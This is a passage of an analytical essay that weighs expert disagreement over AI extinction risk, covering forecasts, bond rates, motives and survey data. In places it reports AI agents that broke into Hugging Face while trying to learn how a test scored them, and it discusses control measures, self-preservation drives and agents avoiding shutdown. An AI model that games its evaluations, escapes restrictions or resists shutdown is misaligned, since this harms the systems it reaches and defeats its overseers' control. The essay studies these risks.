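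Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion. They think companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. Control here means measures outside the model, such as cutting off its internet access. They would spend additional money on control rather than alignment. They also tell security practitioners that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem, and that today's methods will stop working on more capable agents unless companies invest in improving those methods.

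Relying on restrictions is sensible for agents like those of July 2026, but it is riskier as a long-term plan, because an agent that keeps looking for ways around its restrictions only has to find one. Better alignment would give agents less reason to look for ways around them.

#### Caught and fixed?

If the incidents were ordinary security failures, somebody should have caught them and fixed the cause. The attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But Singal points out that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. As a technology company, Hugging Face had the skills to detect an intruder, which a small hospital might have lacked.

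In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and a new system for reporting them. The Indian Express asks how far such incidents support the claim that capable AI may become difficult to control. For the six new cases, the answer depends largely on what precautions were in place. An agent that exploits a gap nobody had closed adds little to what the July attack had already shown, but the claim would have much stronger support if an agent got past controls that competent people had built specifically to stop it.

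## Why do some distrust the forecasts and the people who make them?

Many people dismiss the warnings without having any view on world models or instrumental convergence. They remember earlier predictions of AGI that proved wrong, and they see investors buying thirty-year bonds as if they expected no major change. Some also suspect that the people giving the warnings are selling something or have joined a kind of religion.

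### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950. They classed 62 as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work look important, but too late for anyone to check the prediction during the predictor's career.

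The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also had reason to expect poor forecasts, because people who predict AGI almost never find out whether they were right. Experts judge best when they find out quickly, as weather forecasters do.

Part of the paper turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that its comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction appealed to expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

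| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people working on AGI were the most likely to predict it within 10 to 25 years. They may have known more than the others, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was close.

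A bigger problem with the argument is that only predictions that were too early can have failed so far. A 1990 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2150 may be off by a century, but nobody can show that yet. A list of failures therefore can't show that forecasters lean towards early dates.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for AGI has moved earlier, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in December 2024. If AGI were always twenty years away, the date would have moved a year later every year. The latest answer does fall in the suspicious range of about twenty years, but the AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a forecaster trying to avoid being caught out would be unlikely to choose next year.

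### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of smaller steps are a better test because they can turn out too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a large tournament. Participants underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

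The experts' later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AI had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.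 In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could sensibly predict a solution date.

If either proof turns out to be correct, the milestone arrived at least 13 years before the experts' date. That would fit the pattern of experts expecting too little progress, but it wouldn't make a 60% chance by 2040 a bad forecast, since that allowed for an early arrival.

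The tendency to underestimate AI progress may apply only to what AI can do in tests. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 analysis, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance. So a sceptic can accept that experts underestimate AI's test scores and still doubt that they underestimate its effect on the world.

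#### How the early dates are doing

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, compared the first year of the group's own scenario with what had happened and found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

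The group would have scored 75% if it had averaged all 15 predictions individually, but seven were about computing power, so it averaged by category, which gave a lower score. It was more generous with predictions it couldn't measure. In the scenario, programmers give instructions to AI agents through Slack or Teams. Few programmers did this, but the group judged the spirit of the prediction correct.

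An older and very influential model by Ajeya Cotra erred in the other direction. According to a review quoted in a comment under the grading, its figures for spending and the price of computing power were close, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. That error alone made its dates for AGI much too late.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

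These forecasters also revise their dates often. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Daniel Kokotajlo had given this kind of acceleration only about a 4% chance. Forecasters should revise substantially when something they thought so unlikely happens, but it is also a reason to trust their next forecast a little less.

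Naam judges the original scenario more harshly. By his November figures, AI was completing real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, and *AI 2027* had overestimated the length of such tasks by a factor of more than 100. That gap is only about seven doublings, so AI would close it in a little over two years if task length doubled every four months, but Naam finds slower growth.

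People who worry about AI don't necessarily trust the labs' dates either. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave that about a 6% chance.

### Why are interest rates so low?

Some economists prefer to look at what people do with their money. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected AGI soon, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

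People who expect to be far richer in 2045 have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, and those who expect to be dead by then have even less reason to save. Either way there are more borrowers and fewer lenders, so interest rates have to rise. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that this should affect even US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

The standard formula, with extinction added, is

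r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1.

- With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, r = 1% + 0% + 2% = 3%.
- If AGI raises growth to 20%, r = 1% + 0% + 20% = 21%.
- If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, r = 1% + 10% + 2% = 13%.

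Actual rates are far below the last two figures. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% in early 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 2.5% in 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market is badly wrong.

#### What a low rate can rule out

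The example assumes that everyone is certain about AGI, and the effect is much smaller if they aren't. If a bond pays $100 in thirty years, the money is worthless to its owner if everyone is dead by then, and worth very little if everyone is extremely rich. Someone who gives those two outcomes a combined chance of 10% would pay about 10% less for the bond, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate over thirty years.

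| Chance that AGI makes the money nearly worthless | Added to the thirty-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

A bond rate of 2.5% is very hard to reconcile with investors being almost certain of AGI, but we can't use it to tell whether they give AGI a 5% chance or a 20% chance, because other factors move the rate by more than that difference would. The same bonds paid slightly less than nothing in late 2021. If AGI alone had caused the rise since then, investors would have gone from ignoring it to giving it a nearly 60% chance. Inflation, central banks and government borrowing are much more likely causes.

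Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect food and clothes to become very cheap may stop saving. But if they expect doctors in 2045 to be selling an extra fifty years of healthy life, they may save every dollar they can.

Making money by correcting the market is also difficult. Someone who bets on rising interest rates because they expect the world to end profits only if other investors come to agree before it does. Ordinary people who expect to die in 2035 can't easily take out loans to be repaid after that, because banks want repayments before then or a house as security.

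Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes an effect that strengthens the original argument. If AI takes over people's jobs and the income goes to whoever is already wealthy, everyone has a reason to compete for wealth beforehand. In his main scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.5% and 3.75%, according to Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, and prices in April were 3.8% higher than a year before, so the real short-term rate was close to zero. But short-term rates are a poor guide to what investors believe, because the Federal Reserve sets them.

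#### Anthropic's shares

Stock investors seem to expect more from AI. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their initial offering price when they began trading on 19 November 2026. Most of that gain may have been lost by the close, judging by the company's reported value at that point.

A high share price is evidence that investors expect profits, which Anthropic could earn from ordinary software without building AGI. It is hardly evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction. The Business Times calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". If AI kills everyone, an investor who held cash does no better than one who bought the shares, so investors can ignore that outcome when deciding whether to buy.

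### Do the warners have something to sell?

The technology critic Paris Marx and others have argued that talk of dangerous AI is advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors. Messer thinks the motive is vanity. He writes that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important".

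Messer co-founded an AI company, so by his own standard we should also ask what he gains from telling readers that AI will be "magical". He says the same people warned about jobs until late 2023, then switched to extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. But warnings about dangerous AI are much older. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala, one of whom worked at MIRI, cited a 2008 paper on the subject. Messer also quotes Anthropic's own economists, who found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. A company that wanted to frighten people into buying its product would have little reason to publish that finding.

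#### Who would gain from regulation?

Sacks's argument has a sound economic basis. A $20 million annual safety audit is a trivial expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would put a start-up with $10 million out of business. A collective slowdown could help whichever company is ahead, as long as its rivals have to slow down too.

Whether a rule protects large companies depends on its details, though. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only the largest developers, not start-ups. A licence that every developer needed would be much better for Anthropic and OpenAI.

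Bode thinks AI staff developed moral concerns conveniently late, after years of high pay, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk used the public's fear to support their call for a slowdown.

#### Resignations and silence

Resignations are hard to explain as advertising. Robert O'Callahan left a job he enjoyed at Google, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. People can give up money to get attention, but most who give it up probably believe what they are saying. We can learn little from their sincerity about the motives of the executives who stay.

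Mowshowitz adds that labs discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, published interviews on the subject with lab employees, most of whom had already left. He argues that a company using fear as marketing wouldn't silence its own staff, whose warnings would be the most convincing.

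This is weaker evidence than he thinks. Marketing departments like to control what staff say, so a company might well let its chief executive talk about danger while discouraging everyone else from doing so. The silence at Anthropic isn't very strict either, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both publicly supported Coxon's warning within hours and kept their jobs.

#### Doubting the speaker and doubting the claim

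Even a proven motive wouldn't show that a warning is false. Suppose Clara gives AI a 10% chance of being catastrophically dangerous. She then hears an executive warn about it, and thinks he would be 90% likely to do so if the danger were real and 30% likely if it weren't. Her estimate should rise to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25, or 25%.

She later learns that he is paid to frighten people and would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. That makes his warning worthless as evidence, so she should go back to 10%. Going to zero would be a mistake, because his unreliability isn't evidence that AI is safe.

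Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim, as with METR's report on Anthropic. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. It takes no money from AI labs but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast, though worrying to researchers, might have appealed to investors.

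Similar data from another company is a better check than anyone's motives. Later in November, OpenAI published more detailed figures on its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. (Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has no obvious reason to favour it.) This doesn't refute METR's finding, because the two companies may differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its speed. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

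### Does extinction distract from present harms?

In October 2026, the newsletter Arc Digital argued that fixating on an apocalypse means ignoring the problems that existing AI causes. It also said that society has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies are a useful distraction for anyone who opposes using those methods.

Extinction headlines didn't clearly distract readers from AI's present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so the complaint about distraction is more plausible when applied to officials. How much it matters if officials are distracted depends on whether extinction risk and present harms need different laws. In a statement submitted for the Senate hearing on rogue AI, Alex Turner called for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting, and real liability for developers. All of these could also help someone whose insurer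 used a faulty AI system to refuse their treatment. That person would gain much less from research on aligning superintelligence, and a law on biased hiring software would do little about superintelligence.

The complaint that extinction risk distracts from discrimination and fraud is about priorities, so it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. If the risk is close to zero, almost any attention to it is wasted, but if it is 10%, it would be strange to call it a distraction, even though discrimination and fraud are still serious.

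### Is it a religion?

Arc Digital also says that a small group dominates AI safety and believes in the coming of superintelligence "with a certainty and devotion resembling religion". The belief resembles religion in that some believers expect a vastly superior being to arrive soon and bring either paradise or the end of the world, and a few claim to have understood this before everyone else.

Armstrong and Sotala tested one version of the idea, sometimes called the "Rapture of the Nerds". If hope of escaping death drives the predictions, people should expect AI to arrive just in time to save them. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the person who made it would live. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the person's expected death, so this explanation doesn't fit most of them. (The spreadsheet error didn't affect this test.)

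The word "certainty" also doesn't fit many of the people it is applied to. The AI Futures Project states its forecasts as probabilities, and in 2025 it moved its dates back when progress looked slower. Religious groups have also revised their dates for the end of the world, usually after the predicted date had passed, but they seldom publish beforehand which measurements would change their minds. The word fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares better, since they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

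A more useful complaint is that the people who make and check these forecasts belong to a very small community. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, gave two of the most alarming responses to the Anthropic report, and they are married to each other. They could both be right, but friends and colleagues who read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. The agreement among individual researchers in November deserves less weight because most of them had just read the same METR report, and treating each new forecast as separate confirmation counts that report several times.

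## What separates alarmed from unalarmed experts?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists P(doom) estimates from named experts that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Most AI researchers are far from both extremes. Surveys and a long organised debate suggest that alarmed and unalarmed experts disagree partly about when AGI will arrive, but more about whether people could control it and how far to trust arguments that nobody can test yet.

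### Is expecting extinction a fringe view?

In the week Jacob Coxon resigned, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times called the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". That description is probably right for the view that extinction is likely, but a 10% chance is not a fringe estimate.

The best evidence comes from the four AI Impacts surveys. The early medians are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

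| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

Opinion shifted less than the median's rise from 5% to 10% suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until about half of them say 10% or more, and then jump. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% did, depending on how the question was asked.

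Only 26% of the 2024 respondents put the chance of disaster at 25% or higher. The share who thought disaster more likely than not can be no higher, and is presumably much lower. The question also covered permanent loss of human power, so even fewer can have expected extinction.

Nate Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome", a minority view. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is less unusual, since about half of the researchers had already given a figure of 10% or more. But Hubinger's claim is stronger because he meant only extinction, and within ten years.

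Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A journalist could truthfully describe this latter group, about a third of all respondents, either as optimists or as people who think AI might end humanity.

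A fairly high risk estimate doesn't necessarily make someone alarmed, either. Portfolio reports that 34% of researchers in the 2024 survey said a slower pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, while 34% chose a faster pace and 29% the current one. If 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance and only 34% preferred a slower pace, at least about one in six must have seen that much danger without preferring to slow down. More than half favoured slowing or stopping in the November 2026 survey that Sandle covered, but the question was too different to show how much opinion had changed.

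Researchers also worry more about other risks than about existential risk. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

Some alarming figures cover much smaller disasters than readers might assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" included any financial loss over $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

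### Do the worried just expect AGI sooner?

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive, though sceptics often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away.

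Researchers can doubt that current methods are enough for AGI and still expect it soon. In Cybernews' October 2026 survey, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% said current methods are enough, according to Playtech. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have both said a breakthrough was needed and thought AGI was here or less than five years away, since the two shares add up to 118%. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

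Opinions about recursive self-improvement don't reliably predict alarm either. In 2016, only 29% of AI Impacts respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely. In 2026, 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents said AI could already improve itself, and another 21.4% expected it to within two years. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

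Experts expected more from AI than the public did and were also more positive about it, which is further evidence against a simple link between high expectations and fear. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. Portfolio reports that 56% of the AI experts in a Pew study published in 2025 expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

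Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect. Technical knowledge could explain that gap only if it differed a lot between the men and the women, which seems unlikely because Pew recruited both from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

### Tools or agents?

To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and looked at which answers went together.

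He found two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

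The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
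| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers did expect AGI sooner than the others, so timelines matter somewhat within the field. But the groups nearly agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, and disagreed much more about whether an off switch would deal with the problem. An academic who expects an AI to develop such a drive, but is confident of being able to shut it down, has little reason for alarm.

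These averages warrant a lot of caution. Every figure in the safety researchers' column is a whole number divided by seven, so the figures probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. The clusters also overlap, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks were overstated.

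#### What familiarity shows

Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. He asked them how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

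He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

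Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but familiarity with the research would also correlate with concern if the concern came first. Someone who finds the basic argument frightening reads more and learns the vocabulary, while someone who finds it silly stops after one article. Similarly, people who can explain what a "rising sign" is are more likely to believe in astrology, but their familiarity with it isn't evidence that astrology is true.

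The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, but it would be just as unfair for a sceptic to suggest that they worry because they don't know how the systems work.

An experiment would separate the two explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned people a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI, and then asked for their opinions again. The warnings made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against ignorance being the main cause of scepticism, because people read for only five minutes and only 87 got that far in the survey.

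### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in April and May 2023, when it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the 2024 report.

The 22 participants were a concerned group of AI specialists and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters. Over dozens of hours of work, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

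Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The blog Ethical Psychology quotes a press article which similarly argues that a lack of information can't be the cause if so much exposure to opposing views changed so little.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and neither was confident that it would go well. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed mostly about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

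That disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many untested steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are sensible precedents, and further debate seems unlikely to settle how much weight each deserves.

Other sceptics reason similarly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, prefers to examine what systems can do and how people use them, and compares going to an AGI risk conference to attending another faith's service. Alarmed experts reply that nobody can wait for an extinction to confirm the theory.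 Both sides could still test the steps that lead up to one, and the institute asked its participants to identify such tests.

#### What would change their minds?

Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. The concerned group's best questions were mainly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

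One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or about one percentage point out of twenty.

Invented numbers can show why the gap is so stubborn. Karl is concerned and Sofia is sceptical.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk estimate now | If evaluators find it | If they don't |
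|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 50% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Sofia | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | About 0.05% |

A positive finding would raise Sofia's estimate tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%, and Karl's from about 20% to 25%. The gap between them would therefore grow from about 20 percentage points to 24, and it would shrink only if there were no positive finding. But Karl's estimate would fall from 200 times Sofia's to 25 times, so measuring the gap in percentage points understates how much a sceptic like Sofia would change her mind.

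#### Has any of it happened?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest event so far to the real demonstration the sceptics wanted. But OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew about them, so the attack didn't show that they could avoid shutdown. The agents were also trying to learn how a test scored them, which is a modest form of power-seeking.

Whether the attack should count depends on the criterion's exact wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary on the forum LessWrong complained that one version seemed much harder than the others. It required an AI system that could infiltrate secure private computing clusters and operate across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The July agents managed the break-in, but nobody showed that they could keep copies of themselves running elsewhere.

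The concerned group's questions about alignment are still open too, and even Anthropic's alignment researchers differ in how hopeful they sound. New estimates from the original 22 participants would be useful. If the sceptics' estimates barely changed after a real attack, that would suggest their demand for demonstrations mattered less than they thought.

### Who answers and who gets quoted

All of these numbers depend on who responded. About 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey didn't reply. If 51% of those who replied see at least a 10% risk but only 30% of the others do, the figure for everyone contacted is about 32%. The survey could equally have understated the share. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make the predicted dates for AGI earlier without respondents being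 more afraid of it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey and the headlines about a "5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity. A common complaint about the survey is that only some respondents got each extinction question. AI Impacts answers that it randomly assigned different wordings to check whether the wording mattered, and that everyone who finished the survey also answered a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. That is a good answer about the wording, but it can't show what the people who never replied think.

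Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the adversarial collaboration, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended people for its concerned group. The result is therefore better evidence about why those specialists disagree with superforecasters than about AI experts in general. Leaders and thinkers in AI safety give unusually high estimates of the risk. When 59 of them answered a survey before a summit in February 2026, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%.

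Lab employees are the hardest group to measure, and the AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent them. Their jobs could influence their opinions in either direction. A researcher who thinks AI is harmless may join a lab for the work, and one who thinks it is dangerous may join a safety team to reduce the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly lowered that risk.

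Nanda is one of 12 current and former lab employees whose interviews Palisade Research has released, out of 22 it recorded. Another, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her, because a lab pays her salary.

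Journalists are often more selective without saying so. Two days after Coxon's thread, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. Another editor could have found nine who think the idea is nonsense, and readers of either list would learn almost nothing about how common each view is.

A summary can exaggerate an estimate that the article itself reports accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly says that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but the summary at the top attributes it to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" and says it is for "this decade". The estimate is Hubinger's alone and runs to 2036, not 2030.
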